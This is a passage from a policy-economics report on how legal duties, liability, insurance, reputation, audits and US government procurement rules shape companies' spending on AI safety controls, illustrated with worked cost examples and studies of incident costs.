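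### Slower adoption and the advantage of size

The main objection to legal duties is that they slow the adoption of useful AI and favour large companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and documentation over more sales. If the paperwork for a system costs €200,000 regardless of sales, it takes 10 per cent of the revenue from a product that earns €2 million, but 0.1 per cent from one that earns €200 million.

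Europe's data protection law offers some evidence that legal duties change what organisations do. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 websites and found that their use of outside technology suppliers fell by 15 per cent in the week after enforcement began in 2018. Websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, so concentration in that market rose by 17 per cent. Overall, these effects disappeared by the end of the year, but they lasted longer in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

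Lawmakers can limit this advantage by asking less of small companies. The US frontier laws exempt them from the main duties, and the AI Act allows them simplified documentation and lower fines. However, a small company's chatbot can harm each person it misleads as much as a large company's can, so an exemption based on size alone leaves some serious risks uncontrolled. A weak minimum can also backfire, as Laufer and colleagues' model shows.

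Slower adoption is a loss only if the AI use was worth its full cost. In the worked example, the €3 million standard raises the company's expected cost from €3 million to €4 million, so it stops only uses worth between €3 million and €4 million to the company. Even with the best controls, each of these uses costs society €7 million. Unless customers gain at least another €3 million, society is better off without them. The objection is stronger when a rule requires the same paperwork for harmless uses, because it then delays a useful product and prevents little or no harm.

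### Paying for harm afterwards

Liability avoids some of these problems, because no authority has to decide in advance how much each company should spend. If the example company had to pay for the whole €40 million of harm from a failure, it would choose to spend €3 million on controls without being told to.

In practice, liability makes a company pay for only part of the harm it causes. Air Canada had to compensate only Moffatt, not any other passengers its chatbot might have misled. In the invented example of the travel company, 50 of 1,000 misled customers pursued a claim, costing the company US$1,000 each. The US$120,000 check on refund answers would pay for itself only if more than 120 customers claimed. The 1,000 customers lost US$300,000 in total, so each of the 50 claims would have to cost the company US$6,000 to match that loss. Courts usually compensate claimants only for their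 own losses, so they seldom make companies pay for the harm to victims who don't claim.

Lawmakers can make claims easier to bring. Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, a defence similar to Air Canada's. Another California law, SB 243, lets people sue the operators of companion chatbots for at least US$1,000 per violation. A fixed minimum gives people a reason to sue even when their losses are small or hard to prove.

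The EU is also widening liability. Member states must bring the new Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it will apply to products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product. People injured by a defective product don't have to show that the manufacturer was careless, and a court can presume a defect when technical complexity makes it too hard to prove. The directive also covers damage to property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses, so a passenger given a wrong answer about refunds would still need another legal basis for a claim.

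The directive mainly affects companies that make AI systems, though a deployer that substantially modifies one can count as its manufacturer. It may increase safety spending on a medical chatbot that could injure a patient but have almost no effect on spending for one that misleads airline passengers.

### Companies too poor to pay

A company can't pay out more than it owns, so a failure that would bankrupt it costs it the same whether the harm slightly or vastly exceeds its assets. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. If the example company is liable for €40 million but has only €22.5 million in assets, it will plan for a loss of €22.5 million. The formula then gives αvL = 9, whose square root is 3, so the company does best by spending €2 million.

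The effect also depends on the type of liability. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes to others however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. The next table assumes that reasonable care means spending €3 million on controls.

| Liability for harm to others | Company's assets | Spending on controls | Company's expected cost | Society's expected cost |
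|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ample | €1 million | €3.0 million | €9.0 million |
| Strict | Ample | €3 million | €7.0 million | €7.0 million |
| Strict | €22.5 million | €2 million | €5.0 million | €7.3 million |
| Strict | €10 million | €1 million | €3.0 million | €9.0 million |
| Negligence | Ample | €3 million | €4.0 million | €7.0 million |
| Negligence | €22.5 million | €3 million | €4.0 million | €7.0 million |

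Under strict liability, a company with €22.5 million in assets has a modest shortfall, which costs society about €0.3 million. Strict liability has no effect on a company with €10 million. Negligence works better for the company with €22.5 million, which pays the full €3 million for proper controls because doing so frees it from claims by others, while spending less would cost it at least €5 million.

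But a negligence rule requires the court to know what reasonable care costs, and few AI controls have an accepted standard. The rule also gives a careful company less reason to limit its use of AI. Suppose a use is worth €5 million to the company and nothing to anyone else. The company goes ahead under negligence because its expected cost is €4 million, although society loses €2 million. It would not go ahead under strict liability, because its expected cost would be €7 million.

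Developers' limited assets weaken liability most when the harm is catastrophic. The damage from a national disaster could exceed the value of even the largest developer, and an expected government bailout would reduce the developer's own loss further. Many harms to society also have no individual victim who could sue. For these risks, legal duties and insurance have to provide the incentive for safety spending that liability can't.

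### What an insurer can demand

Insurance can reduce spending on controls. Suppose a policy covers the €30 million of harm to others in the worked example, and the premium is the same whatever controls the company has. The company then bears only its own €10 million loss and spends €1 million on controls, as if it had no liability. Economists call this reduction in care moral hazard.

If the insurer instead bases the premium on the company's controls, the company again has an incentive to spend more on them. The insurer expects to pay out €6 million if the company spends €1 million on controls, and €3 million if it spends €3 million. If the premium equals the expected payout, spending the extra €2 million saves the company €3 million in premiums and €1 million in its own expected losses.

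*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists other ways insurers can influence controls, including leaving the company to pay part of each loss, monitoring its behaviour, making cover conditional on safety practices and refusing claims after gross negligence. For example, the insurer of a refund chatbot could require staff to check a random sample of conversations each month. Insurers can also learn from failures across many clients. If each of an insurer's 500 similar clients has a 2 per cent chance of a failure in a given year, the insurer would see about ten a year.

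Insurers have improved safety in other industries. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured, and US insurers later supported the testing of electrical equipment by Underwriters Laboratories. Inspectors could see many of the dangers, and accidents were common enough to show which precautions helped. Cyber insurance has a less consistent record. Many insurers required little of their clients while competing for business, then began to require measures such as multi-factor authentication after ransomware losses rose around 2020. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* also cites cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information.

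AI is harder to inspect than a boiler, and a model's behaviour can change with each update. Insurers will probably do best with common failures that they can count, such as wrong answers from customer-service chatbots. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts that insurance will add less for small risks and accidents that harm a company's own customers, because customers and courts already put some pressure on the company. It argues that insurance has the greatest potential for catastrophes that harm outsiders, although insurers have the least experience of pricing those.

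Companies with limited assets may also refuse to buy insurance. Under strict liability, the company with €22.5 million in assets has an expected cost of €5 million if uninsured. With full cover and the best controls, it would pay €3 million for the policy, €3 million for the controls and €1 million in expected losses of its own, or €7 million. Some companies would pay the extra €2 million for the added financial protection, but one that considers only expected cost would not.

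*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* therefore proposes legally requiring the leading developers to insure against catastrophic risks, ideally through a specialised insurer that they own jointly. A developer could not meet the requirement by setting up its own insurer. Joint ownership could give each developer a reason to watch the others' controls, since all of them would share the losses. Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper, works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the research. The proposal is reasonable, but the premium would be very hard to set.

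### What the AI exclusions do

Many insurers have moved towards excluding AI risks from their cover. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use such exclusions. Since January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for US insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

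Excluding AI failures from insurance cover can increase spending on controls. A company had little reason to prevent harm to others if its ordinary policy covered AI failures and the insurer did not ask about them. In the worked example, a company with ample assets would spend €1 million on controls if its policy paid the €30 million for harm to others. After an exclusion, it would bear the whole €40 million under strict liability and spend €3 million.

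The effect is weaker for a company with few assets. With €22.5 million in assets, the company would raise its spending from €1 million to only €2 million, and if the system failed, its victims would recover less than they would have with the policy in place. With €10 million, it would not raise its spending, and its victims might get nothing. The exclusion would also remove an insurer that could have asked for better controls.

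Some insurers now sell policies written for AI. In May 2025 the *Financial Times* described a policy from Armilla, sold through Lloyd's of London, that pays when a system performs worse than the insurer initially expected. A chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95 to 85 per cent could qualify, but one that had always been 85 per cent accurate would not. The insurer has to test the system to set that baseline, so the deployer gets a measurement of its chatbot's errors that it may never have made itself.

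## When brand trust rewards safety and when it does not

Customers can punish a careless company without waiting for a regulator, a court or an insurer. If they stop buying after an AI failure, the company loses profit and so bears some of the harm it does to others. A company that values its reputation might therefore spend more on safety controls even if no law required it.

### Four conditions

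Reputation gives a company a financial reason to invest in AI safety controls only when four conditions hold. The failure must become public, and people must blame the company that could have prevented it. Customers must be able to switch to an alternative. Finally, the business the company expects to lose must be worth more than the cost of the controls that would have prevented the loss.

In the worked example, the company bears €10 million of the harm from a failure and spends €1 million on controls, while €3 million would be best for society. It would choose to spend €3 million on its own only if a failure cost it €40 million, so lost business would have to reduce its profit by €30 million. If only half of failures become public, each public failure would have to reduce its profit by €60 million through lost business. A company that keeps 20 cents of each euro of sales would have to lose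 €150 million in sales to lose €30 million in profit.

| Profit lost after a public failure | Share of failures that become public | Company's average loss per failure | Spending on controls | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | €10 million | €1.0 million | 20% |
| €30 million | One in ten | €13 million | €1.3 million | 17.5% |
| €30 million | Half | €25 million | €2.2 million | 12.6% |
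| €30 million | All | €40 million | €3.0 million | 10% |
| €60 million | Half | €40 million | €3.0 million | 10% |
| €90 million | All | €100 million | €5.3 million | 6.3% |

The last row shows that reputation can also push spending too high. When a customer moves to an equally good rival, the company loses profit but society loses very little. A company that fears losing many customers may therefore spend more on controls than the total harm to society would justify.

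Reputation also gives a company a reason to hide its failures. Suppose each public failure costs €30 million in profit. If every failure becomes public, the company's controls and expected losses together cost it €7.0 million, but if only half do, they cost it €5.3 million. The company would therefore pay up to €1.7 million to keep half of its failures quiet, for example through confidential settlements. It would then cut its spending on controls from €3.0 million to €2.2 million.

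### How many failures become public

Le Jeune and colleagues collected 68 chatbot failures and classified each by its most serious consequence for the deployer, leaving out harm to anyone else. That consequence was reputational damage in 87 per cent of cases, legal liability in most of the rest, and financial loss in two.

The paper acknowledges that relying on publicly reported incidents probably influenced this result. Suppose a company has 100 failures, of which 20 are embarrassing and 80 only lead to refunds. If journalists report half of the embarrassing failures and 2 per cent of the others, about 86 per cent of the publicly reported failures will be embarrassing, compared with 20 per cent of all failures.

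The 87 per cent figure also classifies cases by type of harm, not by how much the company lost. Le Jeune and colleagues judged the consequences severe in about a fifth of the reputational cases. Critical coverage in major international media was enough for their highest severity rating, whether or not any customers left.

Most AI failures probably never reach the public. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public collection of reported harms, added 148 incidents in May, June and July 2026. In IBM's survey, 2,000 technology executives reported an average of 54 AI agent incidents a year, or about 27,000 in total every three months. About 4,600 of those would have taken more than four hours to contain. Many of the incidents were too minor to interest a journalist, and the two counts use different definitions, but a shared definition would be unlikely to close so large a gap.

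The main AI incident databases draw mostly on news and trade media (*From Incidents to Insights*, 2025), so they miss failures that journalists don't report. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) describes a search of financial regulators' websites that found 20 trading errors attributed to AI systems, none of which appeared in four prominent incident databases. The regulators' notices were public, but customers who never see them can't respond to them. Companies seldom report their own failures. The companies involved reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to securities filings.

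### Who gets the blame

A customer who hears about a failure may not know which company caused it. When Air Canada's chatbot misstated the airline's refund rule, the public heard about Air Canada, not its software supplier. Blaming the airline was reasonable, because it could have checked the answer against its own website. But if a supplier's model makes the same kind of mistake for 50 deployers, each deployer may be blamed for one failure while the supplier keeps its reputation.

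Blame is hardest to assign when someone uses an AI system to cause harm on purpose. In the records that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, 1,706 of 3,828 such incidents had no named provider or deployer. A person who finds a fake intimate image of herself online may never learn which image generator made it, and if nobody knows, customers can't avoid the generator's developer because of the image.

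The public can also blame a whole industry. Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, found that the financial industry lost 0.13 per cent of its value over three days after AI incidents at five US banks and financial companies. For companies worth US$1 trillion in total, that would be a loss of US$1.3 billion. A movement that small could have other causes. But if customers distrust every bank after one bank's failure, they have less reason to leave the bank that failed, and careful banks are harmed by a mistake that their own controls could not have prevented.

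### Whether customers leave

There is little direct evidence that customers leave after an AI failure. In the cases that Le Jeune and colleagues collected, the deployer made no operational change in 69 per cent, repaired the system in 19 per cent and shut it down in 12 per cent. If many customers had left, more deployers would probably have acted, though some may have made changes that nobody reported.

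Research on data breaches gives clearer evidence that customers leave some companies after a security failure. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, cites work by Lending, Minnick and Schorno, who found that banks lost deposits after a breach and other companies lost a large amount of sales. It also cites Kamiya and co-authors, who found falls in credit ratings or sales growth. A wrong answer from a chatbot may lead to fewer departures because it affects one customer at a time, whereas a data breach usually exposes many at once and gives each a reason to worry about staying.

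Opinion polls are a poor substitute for data on what customers do. In a Just Capital online survey of 1,000 US adults on 18 August 2026, 78 per cent of those who used AI every day supported pausing or slowing its development so that evaluators could examine each new model more carefully, compared with 72 per cent of all respondents. These daily users were still using AI despite their concerns. The question was about the whole industry, so they may have seen no safer product to switch to, or have been satisfied with the one they had.

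The survey suggests that safety could still attract business. Among daily users, 72 per cent said a slowdown would increase their trust in AI models, as did 55 per cent of all respondents. But a single developer can't deliver an industry-wide slowdown, and people who say they would trust a product more may not pay extra for it.

Switching is also harder for some customers than for others. A person who uses a chatbot for recipes can try another in a minute. A passenger whose local airport has only one airline can't easily leave it over a bad answer about a refund, and a company that has connected an agent to its payment system may need months to replace the agent.

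### What share prices show

Event studies estimate the cost of a failure from the company's share price. The researcher first works out how the share normally moves with the market, and then compares its actual return around the news with the return that this pattern predicts. In the simplest version, the difference, or abnormal return, is

AR = R − (a + bM)

where R is the share's return, M is the market's return, and a and b come from a period before the news. Suppose a is zero and b is 1.2. If the market falls by 1 per cent and the share by 3.2 per cent, the abnormal return is −2 per cent. Adding these figures over several days gives the cumulative abnormal return. It includes everything investors expect the failure to cost, such as fines and repairs, so lost trust is only one part of it.

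Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, applied this method to 120 AI service failures at listed companies. The failures reduced the companies' value, and smaller companies lost a larger share of theirs. Recent failures did more damage than older ones, perhaps because investors have become more concerned about AI or because companies now depend on it more.

Failures of accuracy had the largest effect, followed by safety, privacy and fairness. This order fits the idea that investors expect the greatest losses where paying customers notice the fault. A traveller may notice a wrong answer about a refund, but a job applicant, who isn't the system's customer, may never learn that a biased system rejected her. If investors do think this way, reputation gives companies more reason to prevent errors than to prevent discrimination.

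Durongkadej and colleagues found a much larger average short-term loss in their study of five companies: 21.04 per cent, or more than US$10 billion for a bank worth US$50 billion. This average is a poor guide to what an ordinary AI failure costs. With only five companies, one collapse can determine the average. If four companies lost 5 per cent each and the fifth lost 85 per cent, the average would be 21 per cent. The companies with AI incidents also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than others. The incidents may have caused those problems, but companies already in trouble may also have lost value for other reasons.

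Researchers have many more cyberattacks to study. *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) covers 776 attacks on listed US companies between 2012 and 2022. On average, a company lost US$309 million in market value on the day the attack was reported and US$619 million over three days. An average in dollars depends heavily on the largest companies. A loss of US$309 million is 3.1 per cent of the value of a US$10 billion company but only 0.03 per cent of a US$1 trillion one.

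Losses were larger when major outlets such as the *Financial Times* or CNN covered the attack, which supports the first condition. They were also larger for a company's first attack than for later ones. A company whose reputation is already damaged may therefore have less reason to protect it.

Maréchal and colleagues studied the same years and reached a more sceptical conclusion. They found an average loss of 0.89 per cent, which looked very unlikely to be due to chance under standard tests. But the overall effect was no longer significant after two statistical corrections. The first allows for share prices swinging more than usual around big news. The second allows for similar companies' shares moving together, which means that 100 attacks provide less information than 100 unrelated events would.

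If the usual method gave a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points, for example, an average loss of 0.89 per cent would be clearly different from zero. If the correct margin were 1.2 points, the same loss could easily be due to chance. The corrections didn't reduce the estimated loss, so they leave the average effect uncertain but don't show that it is zero.

Some types of incident did have a significant effect. Data breaches cost companies an average of 1.3 per cent of their value, and incidents at health companies cost 5.2 per cent. Investors seem to respond most when attackers expose private information. Maréchal and colleagues found no clear effect for ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier version of the study, based on share prices for 119 companies. It reported the same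 results, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

If an AI failure cost a company 1.3 per cent of its value, the company would have to be worth at least about €3.1 billion to lose the €40 million needed in the worked example. A company worth €500 million would lose €6.5 million. Even for the €3.1 billion company, the incentive would be too weak if half of its failures stayed private.

The average cost of a failure can also be much higher than the typical cost. Maréchal and colleagues cite Romanosky's analysis of more than 12,000 cyber incidents, in which the average cost was US$6 million but the median was only US$170,000, close to a typical company's yearly IT security budget. A manager who judges by typical incidents will therefore underestimate the average loss.

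### How warnings and prior reputation affect the loss

A company's earlier warnings may reduce its loss after a failure. Allmendinger and colleagues report that Jiang, Neyland and co-authors found that share prices reacted less to AI incidents when the company had disclosed the risk beforehand. Investors may already have allowed for the risk, in which case part of the fall in share price came before the incident. Or a routine warning may make a failure seem less shocking. The second explanation would be worse for safety, because a sentence in an annual report costs almost nothing and prevents no harm.

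CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Firms Disclose About Their Use of AI* (2024) offers some support for the first explanation. Companies that disclosed more AI risks had more volatile share prices, so investors may treat the warnings as real information. But riskier uses of AI may explain both the additional disclosures and the volatility.

Investors may also reward a good reputation before anything goes wrong. In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) compared companies with high and low ESG scores, which rate environmental, social and governance practices, over the two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Low-scoring companies did 4 percentage points worse, after allowing for how much each company stood to gain in productivity from AI. The difference came mainly from the social part of the scores, especially data privacy and security.

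This suggests that a record of managing social risks has some value to investors. But an ESG score doesn't measure AI safety controls, and the result depends on a single fortnight. AI news can also affect a company's competitors, so a researcher who uses them as a comparison group can get the wrong answer. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) describes how shares in Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell after Anthropic announced tools for work such as compliance tracking.

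### Why careful sellers can go unrewarded

Buyers could do more good by choosing the safer product before a failure, but they usually can't tell which one that is. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 with the example of used cars. When buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, they pay a price between what the two are worth, and the owners of good cars stop selling.

Suppose a travel agency wants to buy a refund chatbot. It would pay €100,000 for a safe one but only €60,000 for an unsafe one, because the unsafe one would cost it €40,000 in claims and complaints. A safe chatbot costs the supplier €70,000 and an unsafe one €50,000. If agencies could tell the two apart, a supplier could earn up to €30,000 on each safe chatbot and up to €10,000 on each unsafe one.

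Suppose agencies can't tell safe chatbots from unsafe ones, and half are safe. An agency would pay at most €80,000 for either. At that price, a careful supplier earns €10,000 and a careless one €30,000, so any careful supplier would gain by dropping its controls. Once fewer than a quarter of the chatbots are safe, the price falls below €70,000 and careful suppliers lose money on every sale. The market can end up with only unsafe chatbots, even though agencies would have paid for safe ones.

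Buyers can learn about common failures from experience. An agency whose chatbot gives wrong answers every week will notice and can change supplier. Experience is much less helpful for rare failures, because most buyers of a carelessly made product will go years without a serious one and may recommend the product to others. Business buyers have the same difficulty judging their suppliers' security. The law firm Jones Walker warns that a company's greatest weaknesses may come from vendors whose practices it cannot fully audit.

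### Certificates, audits and published comparisons

A certificate can help if it is much harder for careless suppliers to get than for careful ones. In the chatbot example, a careless supplier would gain €40,000 per sale by passing as safe, so the certificate has to cost that supplier more than €40,000 per sale. It has to cost the careful supplier less than €20,000 per sale, or that supplier would earn more by dropping its controls and selling at €60,000. If both could pass with €15,000 of paperwork, buyers could not use the certificate to tell them apart. With half of the chatbots safe, agencies would go back to paying €80,000, and the careful supplier would lose €5,000 on each sale.

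ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard, published in 2023, for how an organisation manages AI. An organisation that follows it must assign responsibility, assess risks and effects on people, choose controls, check how well they work and correct problems. An outside auditor can then certify the organisation. The certificate covers this management system, not the safety of a particular chatbot. The organisation also decides which of its activities to include. An airline could therefore hold the certificate while its chatbot misstated a refund rule, provided the airline had a working process for finding and correcting such errors.

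That process is worth having, and a buyer can reasonably prefer a supplier with a certificate to one that can't say who is responsible for its AI. But the certificate is probably a weak signal of how often a system fails. A careless supplier may be able to pass by writing procedures and keeping records, which can cost far less than real controls. Suppliers also usually pay their own auditors, who may lose clients by being too strict. Data on failures at certified and uncertified companies with similar systems would show how much the certificate is worth to buyers.

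Buyers can learn more from an independent audit of the system itself. Suppose one refund chatbot gives a wrong answer in 0.5 per cent of conversations and another in 0.1 per cent. An auditor who checked a random sample of 2,000 conversations from each would expect to find ten errors from the first and two from the second. If the auditor passed any chatbot with fewer than five errors, the worse one would pass only about 3 per cent of the time and the better one would fail about 5 per cent of the time. For common errors, a fairly cheap audit can separate careful suppliers from careless ones.

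The same method doesn't work for rare disasters. The auditor would need to check about three million conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that happens once in a million. Red-teaming can find some of these failures faster, but it doesn't produce a simple error rate for buyers to compare. An audit result also goes out of date when the supplier changes the model.

Published comparisons can influence companies even if few customers read them. Raji and Buolamwini, whose 2019 work Allmendinger and colleagues cite, studied AI providers after an independent audit publicised gaps in their systems' error rates. The providers then narrowed those gaps. This is encouraging because the audit met the first two conditions of the reputation argument by measuring what the systems did and naming the companies responsible. It doesn't show that public audits would work for harms that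 are harder for outsiders to measure, and companies may improve only what the auditors test.

A ranking based on company documents would be less useful, because a company can improve its result in Just Capital's review of AI disclosure by publishing a policy it already has or by writing one that nobody follows. Respondents to Just Capital's survey also disagreed about who should check AI safety. Eighteen per cent chose a coalition of technology leaders and one in five weren't sure, so a new safety label would have to earn people's trust before it could make them trust a product.

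### When safety claims outrun practice

If buyers pay more for safety, suppliers gain by claiming it. In the chatbot example, a careless supplier could call its product "safe and responsible" at no cost and hope to sell it for €100,000. Buyers who expect this will ignore such claims, including the true ones. A specific claim is more useful. If a supplier promises that an outside tester will find fewer than one wrong refund answer in 500, and offers the agency its money back if the test fails, the promise costs a careful supplier very little and a careless one a great deal.

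Some measures protect a company's reputation more than they protect the public. Jones Walker advises companies to prepare for reputational risk by building "defensible documentation", which can limit lawsuits and bad publicity after an incident. The firm's advice includes testing protocols, and testing before release can prevent harm. But records can make a company look careful even if nobody acted on the test results.

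Penalties for misleading claims can make safety claims more believable. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a 2019 case in which Facebook agreed to pay US$100 million over charges that it had misled investors about the risk of misuse of user data. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the company had described such misuse as only a possibility when it knew it had already happened. Even a penalty that large may not deter every exaggeration. If the chance of detection is 5 per cent, the expected penalty is US$5 million, so a company could still gain from a false claim that brings in more.

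Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues propose in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* that the SEC act against "AI-washing" (exaggerated claims about AI). They also want listed companies to report material AI incidents in a dedicated section of Form 8-K, which US companies use to announce major events, and large private companies to lose their exemption from public reporting. The reporting rule would help publicise incidents and assign blame, because the company would have to name itself. But it would cover only incidents that matter to investors, which would almost certainly exclude a chatbot that misleads 1,000 passengers and costs a large airline US$50,000.

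### A consumer brand, a business supplier and a company without a public name

How much reputation adds to safety spending depends on who buys the product and who gets hurt. The figures below are invented and continue the worked example, in which the company already bears €10 million of the harm from each failure.

| Company | Chance that its buyers hear of a failure | Chance that they blame it | Profit lost if they do | Spending on controls |
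|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer brand | 50% | 90% | €60 million | €2.8 million |
| Business supplier | 80% | 90% | €20 million | €2.1 million |
| Company without a public name | 10% | 30% | €60 million | €1.2 million |

A company with a consumer brand, such as an airline, has the most to fear from bad publicity. Its name is on the chatbot, journalists know readers will recognise it, and many passengers can book with another airline. But the failures that embarrass the company most may not do the most harm. A chatbot that swears at a customer makes a better news story than one that gives 1,000 people the wrong refund rule. A company that responds to headlines may therefore buy a filter for offensive language before it pays staff to check answers.

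A company that supplies other businesses can avoid press coverage more easily, but its clients may notice failures that the public never hears about. A large client can test the product before buying it, ask for error rates and write them into the contract. This makes a good record valuable, especially for a supplier with only a few clients. But clients mainly want to avoid losses of their own, and may pay nothing extra to prevent harm to outsiders. Some clients want fewer restrictions, which was at issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

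A company the public doesn't know may have almost no reputation to lose. Suppose it sells landlords a system that scores rental applicants. An applicant whom the system wrongly rejects may hear only that the landlord chose someone else. Even if she learns the company's name, she can't take her business elsewhere because she was never its customer. The landlord could switch to another system, but may not mind losing one good tenant if another applies the same day. Reputation therefore gives this company little reason to spend more on safety, and any pressure to do so has to come mainly from legal duties and liability.

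## What government and defence buyers require

A government that uses AI requires its own staff to test and monitor the systems they run. It can also demand particular safety controls in its contracts with suppliers, or stop buying from a supplier whose controls it dislikes.

A large client can raise a supplier's spending on safety controls without any new law. In the worked example, spending €3 million on controls instead of €1 million leaves the company €1 million worse off. A buyer that insists on the higher standard will get it if the contract brings the supplier more than €1 million in profit. At a 10% profit margin, that means a contract of just over €10 million. A buyer can also use a contract of that size to get a control removed.

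### Rules for US civilian agencies

Memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), sets the main rules for how US federal agencies use AI. In it, Russell Vought, director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), tells agencies to adopt AI faster and remove bureaucratic obstacles, and makes a set of controls compulsory only for high-impact AI.

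AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. That includes effects on privacy, on access to housing, credit, jobs and government services, and on health and critical infrastructure. A system can be high-impact even if an employee makes the final decision. For example, if an agency uses AI to score disability claims and staff reject almost every claim with a low score, the score is a principal basis for the rejections. A chatbot that tells claimants when the office opens would not be high-impact.

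Some uses, such as diagnosing patients or moving vehicles that could injure someone, count as high-impact unless an official explains in writing why a particular case does not. Agencies must apply seven minimum practices to every high-impact use. The last column shows how these practices apply to the invented disability system.

| Minimum practice | What the agency must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
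| Testing before use | Test for the results expected in real conditions and plan how to reduce the risks | Score old claims whose correct outcome is known |
| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, data, costs and effects on rights, get an independent review inside the agency, and have an official sign for the risk | Check whether equally strong claims from different groups get different scores |
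| Monitoring | Look for worse performance and harmful effects after launch | Compare scores with the results of appeals every month |
| Training | Teach operators to interpret the output and manage its risks | Show staff which medical conditions the system scores badly |
| Human oversight | Provide suitable supervision and, when practicable, a fail-safe | Send borderline scores to an experienced assessor |
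| Appeals | Offer a timely human review when appropriate | Let a rejected claimant ask a person to reconsider |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment when appropriate | Ask claimants where the form confused them |

An agency that can't see a supplier's code or training data still has to test the system, for example by sending it questions and checking the answers. But the practices set no maximum error rate, so an official could sign off on a disability system that gets one claim in ten wrong, provided the agency had done the testing and considered that error rate appropriate.

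If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must safely stop it. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a practice if they find, in writing, that it would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid, and the agency must publish a summary. Chief AI officers must also promote AI within their agencies, which gives them some reason to grant waivers.

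### What agencies had done by the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place. FedScoop asked 28 of them about their progress for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Not all replied, so the findings come partly from the lists of AI uses that agencies publish.

The duty to stop seems to have had some effect. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that didn't meet the standards. The Department of Veterans Affairs published compliance details for 90 high-impact uses, including systems that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It also retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to pre-deployment.

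Other answers were more reassuring than the published details. A NASA spokesperson said the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but according to NASA's list, the monitoring rules were unfinished and nobody had completed the independent review. The State Department's list had no information on appeals for either of its two remaining high-impact uses.

Some agencies no longer had to meet the requirements for some AI uses because they had reclassified those uses as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this for two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records management system. The EPA's one deployed high-impact use still fell short of the requirements.

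These changes may have been correct, since an assistant that drafts emails is rarely a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. The same assistant would become high-impact if staff relied on it to rank job applicants, and the new label doesn't show how they use it. The rule also gives officials a reason to reclassify, because they can avoid the required tests, review and appeals process by judging that a use never met the definition. Having outsiders check a sample of reclassified uses would help separate honest corrections from avoidance.

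Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, did not reply to FedScoop or post updated lists. Homeland Security's missing update matters more than most because the department uses an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people from photographs during law enforcement operations. The department may still have the controls. A partial government shutdown had limited its work for more than 50 days, though Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology points out that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024.

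Waivers were rare. The clearest example FedScoop found was at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Department of Energy waived the independent review of a document search tool. The department had classified the tool as not high-impact, so it probably didn't need the waiver.

### What civilian contracts ask of suppliers

M-25-21 binds agencies, so it affects suppliers mainly through what agencies ask for when they buy. AGORA's *Memo 25-21*, a copy of the memorandum in an online archive of AI policy, includes Vought's advice that agencies buying AI should, where practicable, document a system's known limitations and the origin of its training data, and keep testing it in real conditions. They should also check that the supplier hasn't trained the system on the test questions. If an agency gave a supplier 500 old disability claims and the supplier trained on them, the system might get 99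 per cent of those right but only 85 per cent of new ones. The agency could discover this by testing the system on a few hundred other claims that it hadn't given the supplier.

A companion memorandum on procurement, M-25-22, turns much of this advice into contract terms. Suppliers may not use an agency's non-public data to train commercial models without the agency's explicit consent. Contracts for high-impact uses must include terms, such as access for testing and monitoring, that let the agency carry out the minimum practices. Agencies must also guard against becoming so dependent on one supplier that they can't leave, which makes their threat to stop buying more credible.

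Many suppliers and buyers organise this work with the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. For the disability system, the framework's four functions are *govern* (deciding who is responsible for it), *map* (working out whom it could harm), *measure* (testing how often it does) and *manage* (choosing what to fix and what to switch off). The framework is voluntary and, like M-25-21, sets no error rate, so two suppliers could both follow it and sell systems of very different quality.

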